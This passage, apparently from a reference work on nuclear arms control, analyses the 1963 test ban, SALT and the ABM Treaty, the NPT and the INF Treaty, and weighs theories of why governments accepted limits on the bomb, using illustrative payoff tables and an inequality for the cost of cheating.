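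Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, had about 40,000 letters in his office and petitions with 10,000 names opposing the test-ban treaty. He told senators at the outset that he would support it anyway, then went through a long list of agreements Moscow had broken. Time's *The Congress* quotes him as saying he would not want his tombstone to read: "He knew what happened at Hiroshima, but he did not take a first step."

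The Senate approved the treaty on September 24 by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed. In late July, officials had already predicted between 80 and 83 votes, according to a news report in Papers Past's *Test Ban Treaty*. The speeches and assurances of September may therefore have preserved existing support more than they changed minds, although *Time* wrote that Dirksen's speech had assured the result. Public support had reached about 80 percent by the time of the vote, which also made it easier for senators to vote yes.

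### What did the two sides give up?

The Arms Control Association's yearly tally of nuclear tests shows how little the treaty reduced testing as such:

| | Tests through 1962 | Tests in 1963 | Tests from 1964 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 300 | 47 | 683 |
| **Soviet Union** | 221 | 0 | 494 |
| **Britain** | 23 | 0 | 22 |

The United States averaged about 17 tests a year from 1945 through 1962, and about 24 a year from 1964 until it stopped in 1992. The Soviet average rose too. The three countries had carried out some 450 tests above ground or under water before the treaty, but almost all their later explosions were underground.

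The treaty did create some difficulties for both sides. They could no longer test the largest bombs at full power, or study how explosions high above the earth would affect radar and missile defenses. The Soviet Union had tested underground only twice, so it had to learn a method that the Americans already knew, and it carried out no tests in 1963. Underground tests were also slower and more expensive. At home, the American government had to promise the military more underground testing and more money for the laboratories. These promises did nothing to restrain the weapon, and the treaty might not have passed without them.

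The treaty forbids even an underground explosion if its debris crosses the tester's border, which is good evidence that fallout mattered for its own sake. Governments would have had little reason to include this rule if they had cared only about what they could verify or about holding back a rival's weapons. But the rule did not protect people who lived near a test site inside the testing country.

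On this reference's scale, the three governments accepted to the fourth degree that fallout was a threat, because they bound themselves and gave up something of military value. They did not accept that the bomb itself was the threat. Kennedy told the Senate that tests since 1959 had not substantially changed the strategic balance, which suggests that he expected to lose little by ending atmospheric tests. He also hoped that the treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, which would benefit the United States whatever he thought about fallout.

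The treaty's main benefit was to public health. Strontium-90 in milk fell after the mid-1960s, even though France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. According to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 65304*, Russell congratulated Kennedy but told him that no disarmament agreement could hold unless China signed it.

Cleaner air also weakened the campaign for a full ban. Kimball and Boese observe that the treaty removed the most visible and offensive part of the arms race, and with it much of the public pressure for further agreements. Parents had objected to strontium in their children's milk, and underground tests in Nevada did not add to it. Governments did not complete a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

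## How did arms control coexist with hostility to the Soviet Union?

After 1963, American and Soviet leaders signed several agreements on nuclear weapons while still treating each other's country as their main enemy. This was arms control, meaning agreed limits on weapons between rivals who remain hostile and armed. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave the best-known account of the reasoning in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They wrote that "we and the Soviets are to some extent trapped by our military technology" (quoted in Gavin 2026, *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*). Each side had an interest in avoiding a war that neither wanted, however much they disagreed about everything else. In their account, the danger came from the relation between the two arsenals, which could be unstable enough to turn a crisis into a war.

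Schelling and Halperin claimed that the superpowers had strong reasons to cooperate in military policy itself. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), explains why this was hard to accept in the late 1950s. Even committed cold warriors agreed that the superpowers could negotiate about some things, but most people saw only conflict in military policy. Schelling recalls in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a former minister in Britain's Labour government told him how much the book had changed his thinking. The former minister had known that enemies could have some common interests, but had assumed that these were separate from the conflict.

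Arms control did not have to mean fewer weapons. In a 1960 article that *Dædalus* reprinted in 2005, Schelling wanted to move away from the traditional idea of disarmament and consider any military cooperation with an enemy that made war less likely or less violent. The 1961 article *The Future of Arms Control* leaves open whether such cooperation would reduce armaments at all.

### Why might two governments that want peace go to war?

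Suppose both sides keep their bombers and missiles in the open, where a surprise attack could destroy most of them. In this invented example, peace counts as 0, damage counts as a negative number, and the American result comes first in each pair.

| Vulnerable forces | Soviet Union waits | Soviet Union strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **United States waits** | 0, 0 | −100, −20 |
| **United States strikes** | −20, −100 | −60, −60 |

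Both governments prefer peace to any other result, so neither attacks if it is sure the other will wait. Let *p* be Washington's estimate of the chance that Moscow is about to strike. On average, waiting is worth −100*p* and striking is worth −20(1 − *p*) − 60*p*. Waiting is better only while *p* is below one third, and above that even a government that wants peace has a reason to attack.

Each side's fear of attack can raise the other's estimate of the chance that it will be attacked. Washington might put the chance of a Soviet attack at 20 percent, then raise that figure after considering that Moscow could attack because it feared an American attack. Moscow could reason the same way. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether two rational players who understood this cycle could still be caught in it.

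Suppose each side puts its missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, so that enough survive any attack to destroy the attacker's cities.

| Survivable forces | Soviet Union waits | Soviet Union strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **United States waits** | 0, 0 | −100, −90 |
| **United States strikes** | −90, −100 | −95, −95 |

Writing in Air & Space Forces Magazine in December 1960, Schelling pointed out that accidents cause wars by triggering decisions. A government whose forces can survive an attack can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. If Washington has such forces, striking first gains so little that waiting is better unless it is about 95 percent sure of an attack. The weapons are still as destructive and the two governments may hate each other as much, but a false alarm is much less likely to start a war.

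By the same reasoning, a low limit on missiles could be more dangerous than a high one. Schelling, in *The strategy of conflict*, imagined a country that needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, facing an enemy whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy needs about 200 to leave it with only 100. If it has 400, the enemy must fire two at each and needs 800. If it has 800, the enemy must fire three at each and needs 2,400. A small amount of cheating could therefore make a first strike possible when numbers were low, yet supporters of disarmament wanted the lowest number both sides would accept.

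Missile defenses could also make a first strike more attractive. If a country has 1,000 missiles and an attack destroys 900, a defense that can intercept 100 could stop all the survivors, but it would be nearly useless against all 1,000. The defense therefore helps its owner most if the owner strikes first, which moves both sides back toward the situation in the first table. For this reason, strategists proposed limiting weapons that protected people, an idea many others found perverse. Schelling compared the two sides' retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages.

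The example shows why vulnerable weapons are dangerous better than it explains wars. Jervis finds it hard to name a war that both sides would have called off right after it began, and Gavin argues that the early strategists misread Pearl Harbor and July 1914. Jervis also criticizes the usual calculation for ignoring how much each government values peace. In the first table, a government that expected peace to be worse than −20 would attack regardless of what it thought the other side intended. Survivable forces reduce the temptation to strike first, but they don't resolve the dispute that caused the crisis.

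Schelling did not always put stability first. In July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, he advised Kennedy to plan any use of nuclear weapons as "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". His advice meant deliberately raising the risk his other work tried to reduce. Nitze, by then a Pentagon official, later called using nuclear weapons to signal a "mug's game", because the Soviet Union might answer three bombs with six.

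### The danger in new hands

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and dozens of other countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on July 1, 1968. The treaty treated countries that did not yet have the bomb as the source of danger. It recognized as nuclear powers only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967. All other members promised never to acquire one and to let international inspectors check their nuclear plants. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, though the treaty set no deadline.

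The preamble of the Non-Proliferation Treaty cites the devastation that nuclear war would bring on all mankind, but the countries without bombs gave up the most. The nuclear powers did not have to admit inspectors. India refused to sign because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and it exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

Both superpowers had selfish reasons to want the treaty. Gavin explains that even a poor country with a few bombs could limit what the United States could do, or pull it into a war. The Soviet Union particularly feared a West German bomb. Washington needed West German soldiers to defend Europe but did not want them to have nuclear weapons, so it promised to use American ones on West Germany's behalf. That promise, made because of the Soviet threat, helped West Germany do without a bomb.

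This created a conflict in American policy. A promise to use nuclear weapons first in defense of an ally is easier to believe if the United States can destroy many Soviet weapons before they are launched. But forces that can do this make Moscow fear a first strike. Reassuring West Germany could therefore make the nuclear balance between the United States and the Soviet Union less stable.

### Limits on the rivals themselves

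In Moscow in May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two missile defense sites with at most 100 interceptors each, and a later protocol reduced this to one site. The other agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The Soviet Union could keep about 1,600 launchers on land, and the United States 1,054. The United States had more bombers and was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile.

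Each government could count the other's silos and large radars by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. As with the test ban of 1963, the negotiators reached an agreement by choosing limits that each side could check from outside the other's territory.

The ABM Treaty was a serious concession, since each government agreed to leave most of its own people without protection from the other's missiles. It reached the fourth degree on this reference's scale, but both governments accepted only that an unstable balance between their arsenals was a threat. They did not see the bomb itself as the threat, because the treaty worked by keeping both countries open to nuclear retaliation.

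Even this acceptance was partial. The Senate had preserved the American missile defense program by a single vote in 1969, so Nixon was partly trading away something Congress might have cut anyway. Gavin reports that Nixon wanted nuclear superiority and did not believe the theory of stability. SALT I did not limit the number of warheads per missile, and both countries went on to compete over the quality of their weapons. The United States invested in the accurate MX and Trident D-5 missiles, cruise missiles and the B-1 bomber, and several of these improved its ability to attack Soviet forces.

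The agreements did not depend on good relations at the time, as the events around them show:

| Agreement | What it limited | What the rivals were doing |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968** | The spread of bombs to more countries | Soviet-led armies invaded Czechoslovakia in August. The Senate approved the treaty the following March. |
| **ABM Treaty and SALT I, May 1972** | Missile defenses and launchers | Earlier that month, the United States had mined the harbors of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. |
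| **SALT II, June 1979** | Launchers, including those for missiles with several warheads | The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December. The Senate never voted on the treaty, but both sides largely observed it until 1986. |
| **Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, December 1987** | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers | Soviet troops were still fighting Afghan rebels whom the United States was arming. |

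### How did the idea reach Moscow?

In June 1967 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara tried to convince the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that building missile defenses would only make the other side build more missiles. Kosygin replied that defense was moral and attack was not. Five years later the Soviet government signed a treaty based on McNamara's argument.

In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler attributes the change to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and whom governments consult as authorities. No two nuclear-armed powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had no experience from which to judge how one might start. They relied on abstract models, which gave the people who built them unusual influence. American strategists developed the theory and carried it into the Kennedy administration.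 They and their colleagues also explained it to Soviet scientists at Pugwash and similar meetings, and American negotiators based their proposals on it. The strategists disagreed about a good deal, but Adler finds that they shared enough to oppose both the supporters of disarmament and those who wanted superiority.

A simpler explanation for Moscow's signature is that it wanted to stop the Americans from building a better missile defense than its own, which it could have wanted without believing anything Schelling wrote. The Soviet Union was spending heavily on a defense called Galosh, which few American experts expected to work, and it had reason to fear that an American system would be better. Soviet forces in the 1970s also included large missiles well suited to attacking American silos, which gives little reason to think that Soviet generals had adopted Schelling's theory. Adler's account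 is more convincing about the form of the bargain. Self-interest alone gave each side a reason to limit the other's weapons, but the theory explained why they should start with defenses and why each should give up its own.

### Did arms control make the arsenals permanent?

Alva Myrdal, who had led Sweden's delegation at the disarmament talks in Geneva, argued in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976) that the superpowers negotiated to manage their competition, with no serious intention of ending it. The growth in the world's nuclear warheads, from about 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986, supports her argument, since the nuclear powers had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to work toward disarmament. Governments also built weapons partly to have something to trade in negotiations, and promised new ones to skeptical generals in return for their support. A treaty limit, such as 1,054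 launchers, can also make the permitted number seem proper.

Supporters of arms control can reply that the realistic alternative to the treaties was a larger buildup, not disarmament. Disarmament talks had failed in 1946, when the United States had only a handful of bombs, and by 1972 each side had thousands. Without the agreements, both would probably have built missile defenses as well, and then more missiles to overcome them. The treaties also gave officials practice in defining weapons, counting them and settling complaints, which helped when the two sides later agreed to reduce their arsenals.

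That reply answers the charge that arms control caused the growth better than it answers Myrdal's main complaint. Schelling's theory can explain why 200 missiles might be safer than 50, but it doesn't justify 70,000 warheads. Once both sides had enough survivable weapons, adding more did little for stability, and the negotiators of the 1970s mostly let the additions continue. Schelling and Halperin had also made it respectable to regard a permanent nuclear standoff as a success. People who thought the bomb itself was the threat could reasonably object that a small yearly chance of catastrophe becomes a large one over enough years.

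### Did it make Americans forget the Soviet threat?

Critics on the right worried about almost the opposite. The Committee on the Present Danger was first formed in 1950 to support the military buildup that Nitze had recommended in NSC-68. The New York Sun's *COMMITTEE ON PRESENT DANGER IS BEING REVIVED* dates its second founding to 1976 and gives its purpose as opposing SALT II. Nitze was again a leading member, although he had helped negotiate the ABM Treaty. In November 1976, the committee stated that the principal threat to the nation and to world peace was "the Soviet drive for dominance based upon an unparalleled military buildup".

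The committee thought that agreements had encouraged Americans to relax while the Soviet Union kept building. Eugene Rostow, a founder of the committee, told the Senate in March 1978 that the mood reminded him of the 1930s and that the country must not wait for "a new Pearl Harbor to arouse us", according to the Journal of Civil Defense (1978).

Nitze's technical case was harder to dismiss because it used the arms controllers' own reasoning. Schelling had assumed in his calculation that each missile carried one warhead. By the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying 308 very large missiles that could carry up to ten warheads each, or nearly three for every American silo. A limit on launchers could not prevent this increase in warheads. Nitze feared that after a Soviet attack on the silos, a president would have to choose between giving in and ordering strikes on Soviet cities, which would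 lead the Soviets to destroy American cities.

The critics had several answers to meet:

- About half of American long-range warheads were on submarines, which an attack on silos would not touch.
- Earlier alarms had been wrong. At a hearing in April 1976, a member of the U.S. Congress recalled "gaps that never materialized or proved unimportant", including the missile gap of the late 1950s.
- The most alarming official study came from a panel, Team B, chosen for its views. In its report, which the CIA has released, the panel acknowledged that its members were known for taking a more somber view of the Soviet threat. It made no attempt to compare Soviet forces with American ones.
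- Government analysts disagreed about Soviet aims. An intelligence estimate published by the U.S. State Department sets out one reading in which Moscow expected to gain overall dominance, and another in which its weak economy and its conflict with China made Soviet leaders less confident.

Later evidence about Soviet spending favors the committee's critics, since the CIA concluded in 1983 that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976. The committee was right that the Soviet arsenal had grown under SALT and that the Soviet Union was willing to use force abroad. But its claim that arms control had dulled the public's fear is weak. Americans had distrusted Soviet promises throughout, and the invasion of Afghanistan stopped SALT II in the Senate within months of its signing.

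Jervis traces the dispute over arms control to a disagreement about what it took to deter the Soviet Union. If the United States had to be able to win at every level of fighting, then one side's safety required the other's weakness, and arms control was pointless or dangerous. If the risk that any fighting might get out of hand was enough to deter both sides, they could limit their forces without exposing their allies. The strategist Colin Gray took the first position, writing that the United States could not "afford the crisis stability that precludes first use". Schelling and Halperin had admitted that a safer nuclear balance might make small wars more likely, though they thought this could be a risk worth taking. During the missile crisis of 1962, a local Soviet officer had an American spy plane shot down against Moscow's wishes, which frightened Kennedy into seeking a quick settlement.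 His reaction supports Jervis's view that leaders fear losing control.

### Which changed first in the 1980s?

President Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 with many members of the committee in his government. He expanded the arsenal and in March 1983 called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". By then the campaign for a freeze on nuclear weapons had brought as many as a million people to a rally in New York. The campaign probably pushed Reagan into talks sooner than he had planned, but it did not get a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983 and voted money for the MX missile the same month.

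That December, five scientists including Carl Sagan reported in *Science* that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter" far from the targets. This challenged the strategists' calculation. In the tables above, a first strike harms the attacker because the victim shoots back, but if smoke from the attack ruined the attacker's own harvests, even a surprise attack that prevented all retaliation would be a disaster for the attacker. Other scientists soon calculated a milder cooling, and neither government cut its arsenal in response to the first results. Gorbachev later said the studies had influenced him.

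Reagan said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He and Gorbachev repeated this in a joint statement at Geneva in November 1985, eight months after Gorbachev came to power. In the INF Treaty two years later, they agreed to eliminate a class of missiles. The United States destroyed 846 and the Soviet Union 1,846. Gorbachev also accepted American inspectors on Soviet soil.

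Reagan feared nuclear war while he still regarded the Soviet Union as evil, so his fear did not depend on having a friendlier rival. But it produced no treaty until the Soviet government changed. Jervis attributes the success of arms control in these years mainly to changes inside the Soviet Union, and less to better technology or cleverer theories. American negotiators had asked for inspections for decades and got them only from Gorbachev, which supports Jervis's view.

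Gorbachev's reasons complicate this explanation. He needed relief from military spending, but he also argued that no country could make itself safe from nuclear war by threatening others. If he meant it, fear of the weapon was one reason the Soviet Union became less of an enemy. Most likely, Reagan and Gorbachev both came to fear nuclear war first, Gorbachev then changed Soviet policy partly for that reason, and the change allowed Reagan to act on a fear he had held for years. Economic pressure would still have mattered without that fear, but it is hard to say how far it alone would have moved Gorbachev.

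The INF Treaty is also limited evidence that either government saw the bomb itself as the threat. The missiles it eliminated carried only a small share of the two countries' warheads, and each country could remove and keep a missile's nuclear device before destroying the missile.

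## What best explains when the weapon was accepted as the threat?

American and Soviet leaders failed to reach a deal on control of the bomb in 1946, and in 1950 Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. The two governments did agree to binding limits in 1963, 1972 and 1987, but these addressed narrower dangers than the bomb itself: fallout, an unstable balance between their arsenals, and one class of missiles. An explanation has to account for why they accepted these narrower dangers as threats when they did, and why neither ever gave up its bombs for the sake of mankind.

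### Rivalry between the great powers

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, asked in his doctoral dissertation why states keep failing to take extraordinary action for the survival of humankind. No world body has the authority to act for humanity, so in his theory the great powers decide together whether a macrosecuritization succeeds. It can succeed when they agree that humanity is in danger, and it fails when each fears the other more. Sears named three conditions that influence the result:

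- how stable the distribution of power is among the great powers;
- how much power domestic speakers have over the audiences that matter, and what interests those speakers have;
- what political leaders believe the threat to be.

He tested the theory on the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, on the convention banning biological weapons, and on artificial intelligence.

All three conditions were unfavorable in 1946. The American monopoly was certain to end, and most experts expected it to last four or five years, according to *Chapter 1 Excerpt for Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*. Washington therefore had a lead to protect, and Moscow had reason to catch up. Groves, who wanted to keep the lead, controlled much of what officials knew about the bomb. Truman was only half persuaded that the weapon called for extraordinary measures, and Stalin seems never to have seriously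 considered international control.

Sears's condition that the distribution of power be stable fits the later treaties less well. In 1963 the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, which was building missiles quickly to catch up. In 1987 the Soviet economy was failing and its leaders knew it. The distribution of power doesn't look stable in either year, yet the two countries signed a treaty both times. A defender of Sears could answer that the balance was stable in another sense, because neither country could escape the other's retaliation. That is true, but it replaces a claim about who was rising or falling with a claim about mutual vulnerability.

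The strength of domestic speakers is also hard to measure without looking at whether they won. The freeze campaign of the early 1980s was far larger than SANE had been before the test ban, but it did not get a freeze. How strongly opponents resist may be a better guide than the size of a movement. In 1963 Kennedy could win over the Joint Chiefs with promises of more underground testing, but no similar promise could have reconciled Groves to giving up the American lead.

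### Was control cheap only while people disputed the danger?

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2026) builds on Sears but puts more weight on timing. While the bomb was new and few existed, people disagreed about whether it endangered all of humanity and whether it required extraordinary measures. By the time most agreed, governments had built alliances, armed services and strategies around the weapon, and eliminating it had become difficult.

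The technology scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in technology generally. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about the harm it will do. Once the harm is apparent, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Rabitz 2025, *A theory of international technology regulation*). Rabitz derives a similar pattern from self-interest alone. When a technology is new, uncertainty and very unequal capacities make it hard for states to agree. Both obstacles shrink with time, but meanwhile laws, industries and habits form around the technology, so later rules become firmer without changing much in substance. Weak early rules can add to the problem. Rabitz's examples are nuclear power and synthetic biology, but the 1963 test ban fits too, since it gave the weapons laboratories a lawful way to continue testing underground.

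Deterrence becomes entrenched particularly easily because it seems to make major wars rarer, while making any that occur far worse. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, calls it a "front-loaded good" because people alive now get most of the benefit and later generations bear much of the expected harm. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 in 200 each year. The risk is about 2 percent over a four-year presidential term, 22 percent over fifty years, and 63 percent over two centuries. Every president could reasonably treat other problems as more urgent, and a nuclear war would still probably happen within two centuries. Stärk, in *False Twins*, compares nuclear deterrence with inaction on climate change and finds the injustice to future generations harder to recognize in the nuclear case, partly because nobody can predict when the harm will come and public attention to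 it has stagnated.

The hydrogen bomb is a difficult case for the lock-in argument. In January 1950 the weapon did not exist, so no army or alliance depended on it. Hardly anyone in the secret debate doubted that it would be horrifying, and McMahon, who wanted it built, said so as strongly as its opponents. The danger was widely recognized before the weapon was entrenched, and Truman still went ahead. The lock-in article's defenders could fairly reply that the United States already relied on atomic weapons in general. They could also reply that officials still disputed whether the danger called for restraint, but this is less helpful because people disagree about the remedy for nearly every danger, and a theory that can appeal to any such disagreement would be hard to prove wrong.

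Control was also probably not easy to accept in 1946, when Washington was relying on its few bombs in place of a large army and Moscow would have had to open its territory. Lock-in better explains why governments did not abolish nuclear weapons in 1972 or 1987 than why they did not do so at the start.

### States that expect to last forever

*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) argues that the way states think about time makes it hard for them to accept the bomb as the threat. Modern states assume that they will continue indefinitely, and the system of sovereign states depends on this assumption. Anyone who says that the bomb may end human history therefore calls that system into question. Officials tend to "eternalize" the danger instead, which means treating the weapon as something humanity can live with indefinitely. The paper examines the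 1940s talks on controlling the bomb and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992.

Their argument fits the Soviet reaction to Malenkov well. Molotov asked in 1955 why anyone should build socialism if everybody was going to die, and Khrushchev could repeat Malenkov's warning only after attaching it to a doctrine in which socialism survived. The agreements the superpowers signed also avoided the question of an ending. Officials could treat fallout as pollution, and strategists presented a stable balance as something the two sides could maintain indefinitely.

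Lewis-Jones points instead to identity, arguing that nuclear-armed states have come to see themselves as nuclear powers and that disarmament would threaten this identity even if it made them safer. He concludes that a claim on behalf of humanity will succeed only when states see it as serving their own national security. Kennedy's 1963 message to the Senate fits this conclusion, because he recommended the test ban as good for American strength as well as for public health.

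These two arguments help explain why no superpower gave up the bomb, but they explain little about when governments accepted a limit. The American and Soviet states' sense of time and of themselves changed little between 1961, when Khrushchev refused a partial test ban, and 1963, when he accepted one.

### What a government can check

Rationalist explanations assume that governments compare gains and losses, and they put most weight on verification and on what a government would lose by accepting a limit. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement has to reveal enough to show whether the other side is cheating, but that the more it reveals, the more it may expose each side to attack. If no level of openness is both sufficient and safe, two governments can want the same limit and still be unable to agree on it.

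The Soviet Union faced this problem in 1946, when a survey of its mines could also have guided American bombers. Negotiators in 1963 and 1972 got around it by limiting only what each side could observe from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear verification methods all rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently.

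The INF Treaty of 1987 required closer access. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but permitted the SS-25, a longer-range missile with one warhead and a very similar first stage. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons that came through a closed canister, so they didn't need to open it and learn how the warhead worked. This technique eased the trade-off between openness and security, but it could only help after Gorbachev had decided to let the inspectors in.

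### The five episodes compared

The table compares the five episodes on six factors. It uses rough parity in arsenals as an approximation of Sears's stable distribution of power. "Low cost to existing forces" covers only weapons a country already had, not those it hoped to build.

| | 1946: international control | 1950: hydrogen bomb | 1963: test ban | 1972: ABM Treaty and SALT I | 1987: INF Treaty |
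|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Did governments bind themselves?** | No | No | Yes, over fallout | Yes, over an unstable balance | Yes, over one class of missiles |
| **Rough parity** | No, an American monopoly | No, the Soviet Union had only just tested | No, a large American lead | Yes | Yes |
| **Recent crisis** | Partly, over Iran and the spy affair | Yes, over Berlin and the Soviet test | Yes, over Cuba | No nuclear crisis | Partly, after the tensions of 1983 |
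| **Harm without an enemy** | No | Only as a forecast | Yes | No | No |
| **Workable check** | No | Yes for tests, no for research | Yes | Yes | Yes, with inspectors |
| **Low cost to existing forces** | No, eventually every American bomb | Yes, the weapon did not exist | Yes | Yes, mostly | Yes, mostly |
| **Leaders thought the weapon endangered everyone** | Truman partly, Stalin no | Not enough to outweigh the rival | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |

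No factor matches the outcome in all five episodes. Parity comes close, but it does not explain 1963, when the two governments signed a treaty despite a lopsided nuclear balance. Parity also lasted through the years after 1979, yet SALT II stalled in the Senate and the superpowers concluded no major new treaty until 1987.

A recent crisis is a worse explanation. The crises before 1950 pushed Truman toward the hydrogen bomb, while the Cuban crisis helped bring about a test ban. The difference may come from what people thought had caused the danger. Americans blamed the Berlin blockade on Stalin, but after Cuba both Kennedy and Khrushchev could also blame a confrontation that neither fully controlled. The 1972 agreements also count against this explanation, because they did not follow a nuclear crisis.

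Harm without an enemy explains the test ban better than any other factor in the table, but it doesn't explain the 1972 limits on missile interceptors or the 1987 agreement to destroy missiles. No one had fallen ill because of Soviet interceptors. The Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986 did spread radiation across Europe, and Gorbachev said afterward that it showed what a nuclear war would do. But the radiation came from a power station, not from the missiles he agreed to destroy.

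Leaders' beliefs do not explain the 1972 ABM Treaty, at least on the American side, because Nixon wanted nuclear superiority and did not believe in the theory behind the treaty. Brezhnev may have been more frightened than Nixon. Adrian Danilevich, a Soviet general, later recalled that Brezhnev trembled during a 1972 exercise when officers asked him to launch practice missiles. In other cases, leaders had feared nuclear war for years before they signed a treaty. Khrushchev called nuclear war unthinkable in 1956, seven years before the test ban, and Reagan said in 1982, five years before the INF Treaty, that it must never be fought.

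Neither of the two rationalist factors explains what happened in 1950. Renouncing the Super would not have required the United States to give up any existing bombs. The United States also had a way to check compliance. An American aircraft had collected debris from the Soviet test only weeks before the committee met, and Fermi and Rabi expected the same methods to reveal a hydrogen bomb test.

### How much would it hurt if the other side cheated?

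The check in 1950 would have come too late, because by the time American aircraft collected debris from a Soviet hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union would already have had one. In 1972, by contrast, a nationwide missile defense would have needed large radars that took years to build and could be photographed by satellites, so the other side would have had time to respond.

A simple inequality shows how this fits with the other factors. Suppose a government accepts a limit only if

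*B* > *C* + *p* × *L*

where *B* is the benefit of the limit, *C* is the value of what the government gives up, *p* is the chance that the rival cheats and gains from it before anyone can respond, and *L* is the loss if that happens. Let *B* be 10 and *C* be 2, both invented numbers. If *L* is 1,000, the government should refuse unless *p* is below 0.8 percent. If *L* is 50, it can accept a chance of almost 16 percent. Verification has to be nearly perfect in the one case and only fairly good in the other.

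In 1946 *L* was enormous, because a country that hid a few bombs would have been the only one with any. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of Craig and Radchenko's book, both superpowers concluded that partial cooperation would protect no one. By 1963 each had enough weapons to survive substantial cheating. A secret explosion in space might have taught Soviet designers something, but it would not have disarmed the United States. In 1987 each side would have kept thousands of long-range warheads even if the other had hidden some medium-range missiles.

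The growth of the arsenals therefore made small limits safer, because cheating could do less damage, but it also made abolition harder by entrenching the weapons, as the lock-in article argues. Abolition would also bring back the problem of 1946, because a few hidden bombs matter more as the total approaches zero. This is probably the best explanation for why the superpowers accepted several narrow dangers as the threat but never the bomb itself.

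The idea that the weapon was accepted as the threat when the loss from cheating (*L*) was small fits all five episodes, but only if the loss in 1950 counts as large. The Joint Chiefs thought it was large, while the advisory committee trusted existing bombs to deter Moscow. Estimating *L* partly meant judging what the Soviet Union would do with an advantage. Beliefs and framing therefore affected the estimate, because someone who already saw Moscow as the main danger would judge the loss larger.

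The treaty banning biological weapons, one of Sears's cases, is a further test that is not in the table. Governments signed it in 1972 without a formal system of verification, so *p* was high. The inequality implies that they would sign only if they expected to lose little from cheating, and the American government probably did. Nixon had ended the American program to develop biological weapons in 1969, and the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union went on to violate the treaty on a huge scale, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites it as a notorious example. Governments evidently did not need a workable check to sign, but without one, the Soviet signature was poor evidence that Moscow had accepted the weapon as a threat.

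### Did governments accept only what cost them little?

A skeptic could argue more simply that governments called the weapon a threat only when doing so required them to give up little. Much of the record supports this. The superpowers tested more often after the test ban than before it, and SALT I left them free to add warheads.

Reagan and Gorbachev's meeting at Reykjavik in October 1986 is even better evidence for the skeptic. Both men feared nuclear war, and they discussed eliminating all their nuclear weapons within ten years. They failed to agree because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield, to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. In February 1987 Gorbachev offered to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately from the shield, and that December they signed the INF Treaty. The leaders and their beliefs were the same in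 both years, but they agreed only on the proposal that required them to give up less.

The ABM Treaty of 1972, in which both governments agreed to leave most of their people undefended, is weaker evidence against the skeptic than it first appears, because neither had a defense that was likely to work against a large attack. The United States finished its one remaining site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and began shutting it down within months, which suggests that it had not given up something it valued highly. In 2002, when the American government wanted a missile defense badly enough, it left the treaty. Still, the treaty had been a real constraint in the 1980s, when it restricted what Reagan could test and members of Congress insisted on a strict reading of it.

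The Soviet Union gave up more than the United States under the INF Treaty, both in missiles and in secrecy. Gorbachev even gave up the SS-23, a new missile, although his generals said this was unnecessary because its range was too short for the treaty to cover. Some of them resented it for years. Still, the missiles carried only a small part of the Soviet arsenal. Washington could give up its missiles more easily because NATO had agreed to deploy them partly as something to bargain with.

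The skeptic is therefore right that, in these episodes, neither superpower gave up weapons its leaders thought essential to its survival. But having little to give up was not enough to produce agreement. Truman refused to renounce a weapon he did not yet have. Khrushchev twice rejected a ban on atmospheric tests before he accepted one in 1963. By then he had less to lose from a ban, but other things had changed too.

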